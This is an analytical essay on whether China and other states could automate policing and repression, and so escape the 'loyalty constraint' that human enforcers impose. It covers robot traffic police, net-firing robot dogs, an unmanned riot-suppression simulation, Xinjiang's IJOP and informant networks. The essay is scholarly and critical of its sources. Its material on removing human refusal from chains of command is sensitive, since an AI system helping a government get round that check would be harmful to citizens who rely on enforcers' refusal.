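# Which States Could Automate Internal Security First

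## What it means to automate internal security

Internal security is the work of policing, crowd control, guarding and political surveillance inside a state's own territory or other territory it controls. Enforcers are the people who do this work, such as police officers, soldiers on domestic duty, militia members and guards. Every government needs enforcers, but undemocratic governments rely on them more because they cannot point to an honest election when people dispute their right to rule. Automating internal security means giving part of this work to machines, such as cameras that recognise faces or robots that block streets.

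Internal security work divides into three tasks. Watching means finding out who is where, what they say and whom they meet. Deciding means choosing which of those people to stop, arrest or disperse. Using force means carrying out those decisions on people who may resist.

Surveillance is the most automated part of internal security. Cameras, phone records and number-plate readers collect far more data than officers could review, so software sorts it. Decisions are less automated. Software usually raises an alert or ranks a list of names, and an officer chooses how to respond. Online censorship is more automated because a program can both monitor content and judge it. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), repeated an Australian ABC News report that a Chinese censorship algorithm could flag a picture of one banana and four apples in a line, since the fruit resembles the famous photograph of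 a man blocking a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. The use of force is the least automated. Police fly drones that carry cameras, loudspeakers or tear gas, but a person normally controls anything that could hurt someone.

A government can automate nearly all of its surveillance and still depend, in a severe crisis, on several thousand people being willing to beat or shoot their fellow citizens.

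### The loyalty constraint

Enforcers can defect by refusing orders, standing aside or joining the opposition. A ruler who needs them has to keep them paid, persuaded or frightened, and avoid giving orders that too many of them would reject. This limit on the ruler is the loyalty constraint.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in which relying on human security forces constrains a government. A government that mistreats its forces, or the part of the population from which it recruits them, risks a coup, or risks its forces standing by while somebody else overthrows it. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both checks.

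Major General Xu Qinxian's refusal to march on the Tiananmen Square protesters in 1989 is now unusually well documented. Students had occupied the square in Beijing that spring to demand political reform, and on 17 May Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on martial law. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. His refusal had long been known, and *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) described him telling his superiors that the protests were a political problem. The details stayed unclear until 25 November 2025, when a six-hour video of his secret court martial, filmed in March 1990, appeared online. Two historians of the protests told the New York Times that they saw no reason to doubt the video (*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, 2025).

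*The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025) includes an English transcript of Xu's testimony in court. Xu said that his superiors summoned him from hospital to a meeting on 18 May and ordered him to bring 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, with weapons and ammunition, into Beijing by 20 May. He objected that the protests were a mass political movement that called for political means, that the police and the paramilitary Armed Police should suffice if force was necessary, and that a field army should go no further than the suburbs. He added that battle lines are clear in a war, but in Beijing good and bad people, soldiers and civilians, would be mixed together. He said the army as a unit should carry out the order, but "as an individual, I was unwilling to participate."

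His next actions fit the legend less well. He passed the order to his army's political commissar by secure telephone. According to Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026), fellow officers persuaded him the following day to lead the troops, and he issued instructions for their preparation. But Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, had decided the night before to strip him of his command. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison, and he died in 2021.

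Accounts of Xu's refusal conflict on some points. Prosecutors claimed Xu had said that such an order should come from the state, not in the name of the Party. He denied this in court but admitted suggesting that the national legislature could discuss the matter. Torigian suspects that he did raise the legislature but never questioned the Party's command of the army. Xu is also said to have objected to the lack of a written order, but at the trial he said only that a written order would be better, because his memory was poor, and that it could follow later. *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), an earlier statement on the leak by Human Rights in China, described him as refusing to sign a deployment order. The trial evidence suggests that he received a spoken order, which he relayed.

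The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him. Residents stopped it from reaching the centre on 20 May. On 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of people, by some estimates thousands, and the 38th, under its new commander, became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. So one general's refusal did not stop the operation, and his superiors took only a few hours to decide to replace him.

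The constraint comes from the number of people who can refuse, and from the fear that refusal will spread. News of Xu's refusal reached the students at once, and leaflets in the square called him a hero of democracy. Yang had good reason to make an example of him, since, as Torigian asks, what would have happened if every commander had refused? In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought says that the several commanders who refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis probably prevented something worse. Xi Jinping told officers in an internal speech that the Party survived 1989 because the military stayed loyal and the enemy swayed "not a single soldier", an account that plays down refusals such as Xu's.

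Xu's case also helps to show what automation would change. If the 15,000 soldiers had been robots, none of them could have hesitated, and residents pleading with them in the street would have had no effect. But the leadership would still have needed a general to command the robots, and that general could have refused, as Xu did. Replacing only the bottom of a chain of command leaves the loyalty constraint in place higher up. Removing it there too would require orders to pass from the leadership to the machines with hardly anyone in between.

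### Remote operation and autonomy

A person controls the actions of a remotely operated machine from a distance. An autonomous machine selects and carries out an action without a person commanding it. The distinction applies more to actions than to whole machines, since a drone may fly its patrol route autonomously while a person aims and fires its weapon. News reports and sales brochures often blur this distinction, and the word "robot" can describe either kind of machine.

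Remote operators can still refuse orders, but a government needs fewer of them and can choose where they work. In a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, Roff argues that authoritarian governments would want autonomous weapons chiefly for use at home. A reader commenting on the post argues that remotely operated machines might already do much of the job. Riot-control robots could need fewer operators than the number of riot police they replace, and superiors could use digital records to supervise those operators closely. The operators could work in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could keep many unarmed operators in line. The reader adds that robots could break up a protest with less lethal force, because no officer's life would need protecting, and so leave the opposition without martyrs.

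Distance probably matters too, though how much is uncertain. Residents stopped the 38th Group Army on 20 May by standing in front of soldiers. An operator watching the crowd on a screen in another district cannot be surrounded, argued with or recognised by a relative.

Remote operation makes each defection matter more to the ruler, because it replaces a large force, which can absorb a few defections, with a small one. If one person controls ten machines, that person's refusal idles all ten, and the group that could paralyse the whole system becomes small enough to meet in one room. The change still benefits the ruler if he can pick, pay and watch the small group better than the large one, which he usually can.

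Autonomous systems remove the need for an operator, but people still have to write the software, repair the machines and hold the passwords. Roff argues that a ruler who can automate repression no longer has to satisfy the people who carry it out, since machines don't need raises or turn against a policy. Roff concedes that rulers need institutions and that institutions consist of people, but replies that no one has yet seen a system of repression that did without them. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that such a system would work. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI systems will not build their own power bases or defy authority, but on the condition that their owners successfully control them.

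### Three stages

Internal security can be automated in three stages. In the first, assistance, machines help enforcers, who remain as necessary as before. In the second, substitution, machines replace some enforcers. In the third, independence, the ruler could hold power without most enforcers.

Some invented numbers show how the stages bear on loyalty. Suppose that holding a capital city through a month of protest takes the work of 50,000 loyal enforcers, and the ruler employs 60,000. If more than 10,000 of them defect, one in six, the government falls. Now suppose that machines take over the work of 30,000. The ruler needs only 20,000 loyal people, so two in three could defect before he lost the city. In general, if the job needs N enforcers, machines do the work of M, and the payroll holds E, the share that can safely defect is

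1 − (N − M) / E

When M reaches N the share is one, and that is independence.

If the same ruler uses his machines to save money and cuts the payroll from 60,000 to 30,000, the share of the force whose defection he can survive drops from two in three to one in three. He is safest if he buys the machines and keeps the full force. Whether a police force is shrinking is therefore weak evidence of whether its government has escaped the loyalty constraint. The formula also understates the ruler's risk because it assumes that defectors go home, when some will take their weapons or control codes to the other side.

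Which state is first depends on the stage of automation. Many police forces already use machines as assistants, so the first state at that stage would be one that uses them more widely than others, or for a task that others still leave to people. Substitution is visible when a government leaves posts empty or closes them because machines do the work. A rich country with too few recruits might reach that stage before any dictatorship does. No state is known to have reached independence, but a government could come close without outsiders noticing, because the test is a crisis in which the enforcers walk away.

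### Five factors

Five factors bear on who gets to each stage: manufacturing base, capital, surveillance network, need for manpower, and legal or political restraint. A state's readiness is how far these would let it reach a given stage, and a state may be ready for one stage and nowhere near the next. (How to measure the factors is a matter for the comparison of candidates.)

A manufacturing base is the ability to make robots, drones, cameras and their parts at home and in quantity. It lowers the price of this equipment, lets a government replace what protesters destroy, and protects the government if a foreign supplier stops deliveries. States without one can buy the equipment instead. Roff expected states that could not develop autonomous weapons themselves to buy them, openly or on the black market. But buyers cannot easily be sure that spare parts and software updates will keep arriving.

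Capital pays for machines and the engineers to run them, but it can also reduce a ruler's need for the machines. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes and so already depend less on their citizens. The same revenue lets a ruler buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers directly.

The surveillance network matters because machines that use force have to find their targets, and machines that make decisions need records to base them on. A state that has already linked its cameras, phone data and identity registers has done much of the groundwork. It is less clear that such a state could automate the use of force, because cameras cannot disperse a crowd. Very good surveillance might even reduce the demand for machines that use force, if police can detain the organisers before a crowd forms.

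Need for manpower is the factor closest to motive. It applies to governments that cannot recruit enough enforcers and to those that cannot trust the ones they have. A state with plenty of loyal enforcers may not want machines at all, and its security services may well resist them to protect their jobs and budgets. But need alone does not give a state the means to automate, and some of the governments with the most reason to fear their own police are also among the poorest.

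Legal or political restraint means the laws, courts, legislatures and public opinion that stop a government from using machines in ways it otherwise would. It can be weaker than it looks. Forethought notes that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any point. Unlike the other four factors, restraint can only hold a state back. A dictatorship gains nothing from having no courts to restrain it until it has machines to use.

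## China: robot factories and police robots

China has more robots than any other candidate. Over the past five years its factories have installed more industrial robots than those of all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. China also makes 556,000 industrial robots a year, according to the same report. Most are fixed machines that do one job, such as sorting or assembly, and would be of little use to police. The supply chain is more useful, because Chinese makers of electric cars already buy batteries, cameras and lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers) in bulk, and many now build robots from the same parts.

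### What the factories make

Humanoid robots make up a tiny share of this output. MERICS puts Chinese production at 12,800 in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. Hangzhou-based Unitree shipped over 5,500 humanoids that year, more than any other maker, according to *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Capital is also available. Unitree listed on the mainland stock market in August 2026 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of more than 340 billion yuan.

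Humanoid robot output is growing quickly in 2026, but forecasts differ on how quickly. In March, the state news agency cited a Morgan Stanley projection that China's humanoid sales would double to 28,000 this year, in Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026). AgiBot, a Shanghai maker, expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 by itself, its executives said in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). They said the company took more than two years to reach 5,000 robots and only six more months to reach 15,000, in June. If those are running totals, AgiBot built about 10,000 humanoids in half a year. That makes Morgan Stanley's number look low, but AgiBot would still have to triple its pace in the second half to reach the bottom of its own range. The executives also said that the main bottleneck is finding commercially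 viable uses for the robots, not factory capacity. That gives the industry good reason to seek police customers.

Chinese robot makers still depend on some foreign suppliers. Chinese firms make up 63 percent of the key suppliers of humanoid parts worldwide, MERICS reports, which helps Unitree sell at less than half the price of foreign competitors. But one German and two Japanese companies provide 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. Most big Chinese robot makers also rely on America's Nvidia for the computing modules inside their machines and the software that trains them. American export controls have not focused on chips that run inside devices rather than in data centres, but MERICS warns that this may change as the chips grow more powerful. AgiBot's executives also called chips a major challenge, and said the company was seeking several suppliers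 and developing critical parts itself. A cut-off would hurt advanced humanoids first, since a machine that rolls along a fixed route and waves its arms in time with the traffic lights probably needs much less computing.

The state pays for much of this. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine, among its top new industries. A national venture fund and three regional ones have set aside 1 trillion yuan (about 120 billion euros) over twenty years for robotics and other emerging technologies, and some provinces and cities pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects. Most of this policy concerns factories and a shrinking workforce, but MERICS also counts domestic security among the reasons for supporting the industry. It expects robot firms to find it increasingly hard to avoid police or military ties, though many try.

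However, the founder of UBTech, another leading maker, said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. The robots that dance and kickbox in company videos mostly follow a script or a remote operator. Humanoids also cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, while Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, calculates that one pays for itself at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages. A government that wanted robots because it doubted its police might pay well above that price, since it would not be buying them to save wages.

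### Early police robots

Chinese researchers have been building police robots for at least a decade. In 2016 the National University of Defence Technology, a military university, unveiled AnBot, which could seize a suspect with a mechanical clamp and deliver an electric shock, according to Chen's *Meet China's RoboCop*. AnBot chose its own patrol routes and could identify fugitives, but only a remote operator could fire the shock device, according to Popular Science's *China Debuts Anbot, The Police Robot*.

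The South China Morning Post reported that the government later planned to put AI-powered robot police in most cities by 2025, while keeping their number and performance largely secret. The secrecy makes it hard to say how far the plan fell short, but in 2025 Xinhua described Chengdu, Shanghai and Hangzhou as among the cities that had "begun to explore" the use of robot officers.

Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui, has tried a traffic robot called the Wuyou Zhijing R001. NDTV Profit, an Indian business outlet, reports that the robot carries cameras, lidar and radar, directs vehicles with gestures, recognises certain violations and issues spoken warnings. It is unclear whether Wuhu has gone beyond testing.

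The largest known sum is a $37 million government contract in Guangxi, on the border with Vietnam. UBTech won it to supply its Walker S2 humanoids to the Fangchenggang crossing, according to IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*, published in late 2025. If the whole sum went on robots at average Chinese prices, it would buy between about 500 and 900 of them. The robots were meant to guide queues, answer travellers' questions, patrol waiting areas, check container numbers and alert officials when crowds formed. Although the headline uses the word "deploys", the article described a planned deployment. The contract is better evidence of a government purchase than an exhibition stand, but it does not show how many robots reached the border or whether they were useful there.

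### The Hangzhou squad

The best-documented police robots in China direct traffic in Hangzhou, which put 15 of them on the street on 1 May 2026. SUPCON Information, a local technology firm, makes the robot, the T2, which IT staff from the traffic detachment of the city's Public Security Bureau helped develop. According to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the team started in June 2025, studied 28 intersections and collected 1,200 hours of traffic data.

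The T2 is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, rolls on four wheels and wears a police cap and reflective vest. Its onboard computer uses cameras and radar to detect riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles that stop over the line and pedestrians who cross against the signal. SUPCON claims that the robot recognises violations with more than 95 percent accuracy, though strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can interfere with the sensors. Even a 5 percent error rate would mean thousands of mistakes across more than 100,000 warnings, which is tolerable for polite reminders but would not be for arrests.

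The robot does much of its work autonomously. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. it moves between preset positions without remote control, performs eight standard traffic gestures in time with the lights, and speaks to people who break the rules. It uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to answer questions about directions. Traffic police monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform, and the public can contact local police through an emergency function.

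The robot has no gun and no power of arrest, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report. A rider who ignores it can ride on, but if someone disregards three reminders, the system stores the evidence and sends it to a warning centre run by the traffic detachment, People's Daily Online reports. People presumably issue any fines. SUPCON's Cao Hui said the aim was to replace punishment with a timely reminder.

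Almost every number about the squad comes from SUPCON or the police. SUPCON counted 15 robots in Hangzhou and nearly 50 across about eight cities in three provinces, with almost 200 expected by the end of the year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the same Reuters report in August. SUPCON also said the Hangzhou robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings, and that monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines had fallen by more than 40 percent. Reuters could not verify those last figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions.

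The earlier official figures are a reason for caution. People's Daily Online reported that by late June the robots had served 647.7 hours and issued more than 25,000 warnings. If those hours are the combined total for 15 robots over eight weeks, each robot worked about 45 minutes a day, whereas Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026) describes eight to nine hours a day. The figure may instead count the hours the whole squad was on duty. Each robot would then have given a warning about once every 23 minutes, which seems too few for a machine taking over an officer's post. The number of warnings rose by about 145,000 in the next eight weeks, about six times the earlier rate, although SUPCON still counted 15 robots in the city. The robots may have worked longer hours, or the definition of a warning may have changed.

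In September the Hangzhou police told LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, that the robots had deterred more than 230,000 violations in total and had eased the pressure on officers by 30 to 50 percent during rush hours at the main intersections. According to the report, the first version could watch only one direction at a time, which left blind spots, but the upgraded robots can turn to follow the traffic. If the claim about pressure on officers is true, it is the strongest sign of substitution in the Chinese evidence, although it covers only those intersections at rush hour. The police have not said that they cut any posts. One of the squad's officers told People's Daily Online that the robots free his colleagues to handle accidents and emergencies, which is assistance rather than substitution.

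Hangzhou's traffic police tried a second robot at the city's marathon on 1 November 2026. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Hangxing No. 2, a humanoid made by the local company DEEP Robotics, patrolled between posts around a sports centre. The company described the robot as a way to turn fixed surveillance points into mobile ones. A marathon is an easier test than a protest because the crowd, though dense, is cooperative.

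### The police station in Bantian

A robot with "Shenzhen Traffic Police" insignia began directing morning rush-hour traffic on 6 March 2026 in Bantian, the Shenzhen district that is home to Huawei. According to Xinhua, the local government said that trials might extend to alcohol checkpoints, first response to accidents and evidence collection.

In July the Bantian police station, part of the Longgang branch of the Shenzhen police, opened a robotic station. The local news report *坂田机器人警务站正式投用* (解 and 全, 2026) lists its equipment as humanoids, wheeled patrol robots, robot dogs, drones, unmanned patrol vehicles, smart glasses and smart police cars, but does not give the number of each. The machines patrol automatically, recognise abnormal behaviour, help to find missing people and respond to emergencies. The drones fly set routes while the robots patrol on the ground.

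People still make the decisions. Commanders watch the pictures from the robots on a large screen, and issue instructions and move resources from there. According to NDTV Profit, authorities say the robots assist officers and do not replace them, although Xinhua had praised the traffic robot for "substituting technology for police manpower".

The same reports make the robots' publicity value clear. 解 and 全 open with residents raising their phones to photograph the patrolling robots. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) places pictures of a humanoid traffic officer in another district beside pictures of humanoids serving food and making ice cream. Kashgar, in Xinjiang, introduced its own traffic robot for the May holiday, and Xinhua noted that it was drawing onlookers. The state watches the population there more closely than almost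 anywhere else in China.

### Riot control: exhibits, purchases and a simulation

Machines for controlling crowds and suspects appear far more often at exhibitions than on streets. More than 300 companies exhibited at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *순찰돌고 짐 정리하고 그림 맞추고...베이징 로봇대회의 일하는 로봇들* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes one visitor attraction, Leo-2, a robot in a blue guard's uniform that gave preset hand signals from a four-wheeled cart. Its maker proposes it for schools, government offices and amusement parks. Exhibitors of security robots and robot dogs included China North Industries and a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, both state-owned.

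The exhibit closest to using force was a robot dog by the company Nexwise that fires a net at a person from five to ten metres away. In the company's description, quoted by Feng (2026) in *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*, the dog identifies the target, a person controls the launcher remotely, and officers on the spot deal with the suspect. A month later, a dog at a police technology expo in Lianyungang was presented as more autonomous. According to The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie*, it fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it and can respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios. The two accounts differ over who decides to fire. The newer dog may really be more autonomous, or the newspaper may have repeated a sales claim, and neither account reports anything outside an exhibition hall that would settle the question.

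Nexwise has sold robots such as its patrol dog to 30 prefecture-level cities in nine provinces, The Straits Times reports, and Zhuhai, Ningxia and Guangxi use the dog on patrol. China has about 300 cities of that rank, so roughly one in ten has bought from Nexwise. It is not public how many dogs each city owns or whether any has netted a suspect.

Reports of other machines come from exhibitions. *Public security tech expo in Lianyungang showcases hummingbird flying vehicles* (Wang and Liang, 2026) describes a "Mech Squad" of humanoids and robot dogs at the Lianyungang expo, which a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security hosts, but the dog it highlights is a guide dog for blind people with an alarm button. At the same event, Zhao (2026), in *Robotic dog plays officer*, saw a person remotely operating a bomb-disposal robot. Global Times reported that a subsidiary of a state arms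 group had shown a riot-control robot dog at a ministry expo in May 2025. In October 2026, a counter-terrorism forum in Beijing displayed humanoids and robot dogs that carried firearms. *Intelligent unmanned counterterrorism equipment showcased at intl forum* (Fan and Sun, 2026) reports that police or troops had already used some of the displayed equipment in operations, but does not specify which.

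The police product at Lianyungang with the clearest evidence of mass sales was a hand-held spear with a forked, toothed head that locks around a suspect's limb. An officer from Xuzhou invented it after being injured by a man with a knife in 2020. Manufacturers have made nearly 50,000, and police units, schools, hospitals and courts use them.

The most ambitious plan exists only on paper. Researchers led by Du Bo at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that handles riots, published a simulated operation in the Chinese journal Command Control & Simulation. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국에서 드론·로봇개 활용한 ‘무인 시위진압’ 시나리오 공개* and Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* describe it, relaying Hong Kong press coverage. In the scenario, rumours of a military coup bring a crowd into the central square of a large city, where it tries to storm government buildings. Drones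 first scan the crowd, then unmanned armoured vehicles close the roads with barriers. Other machines broadcast messages and jam communications. Finally, drones, vehicles and robot dogs with nets and tasers seize the agitators the system has already identified. The rest of the crowd, cut off from the internet, goes home.

No soldiers or police officers take part on the ground. Human supervisors stay off site and set the machines' ethical limits without giving tactical orders. The machines would thus perform all three tasks of internal security autonomously, leaving only a few supervisors who could refuse. The setting appears to be Taipei after China has taken Taiwan, where Beijing would have particular reason to expect hostile crowds and could trust few local police.

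The scenario assumes that the machines could tell a violent instigator from a panicking bystander in a packed and frightened square, which Il Giornale lists as the main unsolved problem. A Beijing expert warned that such errors could harm innocent people, and that hackers could attack the central AI system and its communications. A jammed or hijacked network would disable the entire force at once, which no mutiny in 1989 came close to doing. At the October forum, Wu Husheng, from the same university as Du, named closer cooperation between machines and special operations personnel as a priority for future work, so the university that published the unmanned scenario is also planning for a mixed force.

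### How few robots there are

China has roughly two million police officers and perhaps half a million members of the People's Armed Police. These commonly cited round estimates exclude the auxiliaries whom local police forces hire on contract. SUPCON's 50 robots amount to one for every 50,000 of these 2.5 million enforcers, and the 200 it hopes for by the end of the year would be one for every 12,500. Including Bantian's machines and the Nexwise dogs probably wouldn't change the ratio enough to matter.

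Neither factory output nor current public security IT spending would close the gap soon. If AgiBot shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and the police took every one, the robots would equal 2 percent of the force and be less capable than the officers beside them. Chinese spending on public security IT more than doubled in a decade, to 25.5 billion yuan in 2025, The Straits Times reports, citing China Daily. At average prices, that entire budget, which also has to pay for software and servers, would buy between 51,000 and 85,000 humanoids.

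In China, M from the earlier example (the number of enforcers whose crisis work machines can do) is close to zero. A robot that frees a traffic officer gives the government one more person to send to a protest, but that person can still refuse to go.

### Will robots arrest dissidents?

Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) that AI already gathers information and increasingly commands, plans and patrols, and that the robots now supporting human officers will go on to arrest dissidents directly. He describes the Communist Party's present system as corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and says the Party wants one that needs few people. But he thinks the unpredictability of an enormous population will remain the Party's weak point, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship.

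Weber gives good evidence of the motive, and the Armed Police simulation, published by people who study riots professionally, supports him. City police have also bought robot dogs that fire nets, which shows they will pay for machines that can restrain someone. But the robots at work in 2026 mostly stand at crossings, remind people to wear helmets and pose for photographs. Accounts of them come largely from state media and robot companies, which both have reason to exaggerate, yet no official or manufacturer quoted in these reports says a robot has arrested anyone. If one had, the government would probably have publicized it.

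The robots are partly publicity, but the traffic robots also give the police practice in dispatching machines from a central platform, finding out where the sensors fail and seeing how the public reacts, all of which a harsher system would need. Hangzhou's squad went from watching one direction to watching all of them within about five months. The ability to use force has not shown similar progress. AnBot could clamp and shock suspects in 2016, but ten years later the robots in the country's best-documented squad have arms only for gestures.

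Crowd control may also be a better thing to forecast than arrest. Police usually detain known dissidents one at a time, at home or in transit, and a handful of willing officers can do it. The Chinese state has plenty of those, and cameras and data help it find the people it wants to detain. Machines would add more in a crowd, where the government needs thousands of people to hold a line and cannot be sure that all of them will. Large orders by the Armed Police for unmanned barrier vehicles would therefore be better evidence of a move towards independence from human officers than a robot that can handcuff people.

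## China: cameras, data and the people who still run them

China has few police robots but many cameras. In 2017 a state media magazine boasted of 20 million. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites an outside estimate of 600 million for Skynet, a national video surveillance project that began in 2011. Weber puts the national total at 700 million, one for every two citizens. There is no official count, and the published figures differ so much that they probably cover different sets of cameras. Some may include those in shops and housing estates.

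### From a camera to a police visit

The process starts with identifying people. During the 2010s, police forces across China bought facial-recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases, and began to combine them. Software compares faces caught on camera with official records, while trackers detect nearby phones. People in China have to show identification to get a phone number, so police can use a phone to identify someone whose face is hidden by a mask.

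Local software then searches the pictures for events. In 2018 Pudong, a large district of Shanghai, launched a "City Brain", a control system that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to illegal waste disposal. It had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. The system has three levels, with neighbourhood platforms at the bottom, town platforms above them and the district centre at the top. In a 2023 procurement document that ASPI found, the Pudong town of Zhangjiang ordered software to analyse 2,300 video sources, and the Chinese technology company Baidu won the contract. The software had to find illegally parked vehicles and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The town can send these alarms up to the City Brain. Zhangjiang did not specify what kind of gathering would merit an alarm.

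Alerts go to a command centre, where officers watch screens and send out patrols. Weber writes that software can now suggest where patrols should go and how many officers an incident needs. In 2020, the Ministry of Public Security's own newspaper reported that the police platform in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street with a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This is one success that the ministry chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often alerts were wrong or officers ignored them.

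People carry out the last step, a visit or an arrest. In criminal cases, software then does some of the paperwork. Shanghai prosecutors have a system that compiles and reviews evidence and can recommend a sentence. Defence lawyers cannot examine the model behind it.

These examples come from different places, and the systems are often poorly connected. Cities bought equipment from many firms, so police software frequently does not work with other systems in the same city. Integration has gone furthest around Beijing and around Shanghai, where neighbouring provinces have begun sharing data on areas that hold more than 20 percent of China's population, according to Weber. ASPI also warns that officials and suppliers have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

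### What language models do in police stations

Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models are cheap to run. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, police use the models to track suspects, connect related cases, write analytical reports and check case files for missing evidence. Police in Yunnan, in the south-west, combine past incidents with data on population movements to predict risks to public safety. Police in Weiyuan County, in the poor province of Gansu, claim their platform can analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles to help decide where officers should go.

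The emergency call desk is another example. The supplier ZKJ advertises software that transcribes calls live, extracts the details, prompts the call-taker for missing facts and writes the summary. It also sells an assistant that phones likely fraud victims to warn them. Call-takers and clerks used to do all of this.

It is uncertain how much of this works outside pilots. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, judge that most police applications are still pilots, that police use DeepSeek mainly to draft documents, and that local bureaus remain "extraordinarily labor-intensive". They cite a 2024 book for the claims about drafting and labour, but it came out before the police adopted DeepSeek, so it can support only the claim about labour. Their judgement about pilots fits the other evidence, since most of the announcements describe what a system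 can do rather than what it has done.

Some products go beyond paperwork. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. Weber gives a hypothetical example in which an officer tells such a system to make sure that a protest does not recur. The system identifies the participants, blocks them from public transport for two days and messages their friends and relatives to discredit them. The police have a maxim of "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and in Yichang and Wuyishan people still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions.

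Automating clerical work also has little effect on the loyalty constraint. It saves a bureau money on typists, but the leadership still depends on the loyalty of the people it would order to clear a square.

### Xinjiang: the most data and the most police

The Chinese state has gone furthest in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data about people and flags those it rates as threatening. According to SecurityWeek, the data come from facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect phones and computers over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits.

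Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the phone app that connects officials to the platform, working between January 2018 and February 2019 with help from a Berlin security company, to learn which behaviour it targeted. Officials act on the names they receive from the platform, and have sent some of these people to political education camps and other detention sites. A group of experts cited by the UN estimated that up to one million people were in camps.

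Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the clearest case in China of software taking part in the decision to detain someone. An official still has to act on an alert before anyone is arrested, but that may not be much of a check. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government AI systems, including IJOP, and found that human oversight fails when the staff responsible for it do not follow the rules. Officials in Xinjiang also had good reason to fear the consequences of letting a flagged person go.

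The platform did not replace police. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted job advertisements and estimated that Xinjiang sought roughly 100,000 new security staff in the year after August 2016, many times the earlier rate. Most of the jobs were for auxiliary police, and many were at small new police stations on city streets. Filling them all would have added about one security worker for every 130 Turkic Muslims.

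Two of the platform's data sources, checkpoints and home visits, rely on human staff, and every name the software flags leads to another visit. So the machines increased the demand for enforcers, at least during this campaign. It is harder to know whether they still do, because a surveillance network may need more people while a government builds it and fewer once it has run for years. In an interview published by IPS News in 2026, an expert on Chinese surveillance said that surveillance in Xinjiang remained so pervasive that activists' own precautions gave them little protection.

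### Informers and grid workers

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that the whole country resembles Xinjiang in this respect, and that people matter more than technology. His book *The Sentinel State* relies heavily on the yearbooks in which local governments and police bureaus record their work. In the interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he said the formal security forces are fairly small for China's size, but the Party adds an enormous number of helpers to them.

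Pei estimates China has as many as 15 million active informants, about one for every 93 people. Local Party bodies seem to run the largest group. Only about 3 percent of what these informants report is "enemy intelligence", such as the activities of dissidents or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. The rest is about what is happening in society generally, which helps officials notice trouble early.

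Police also run their own informants and keep most details about them secret, but a police gazette from Shaanxi province includes a breakdown of their work. About 10 percent infiltrated suspected criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 percent watched places such as railway stations, libraries and shopping malls, and half did general intelligence work, reporting what they heard to a police handler.

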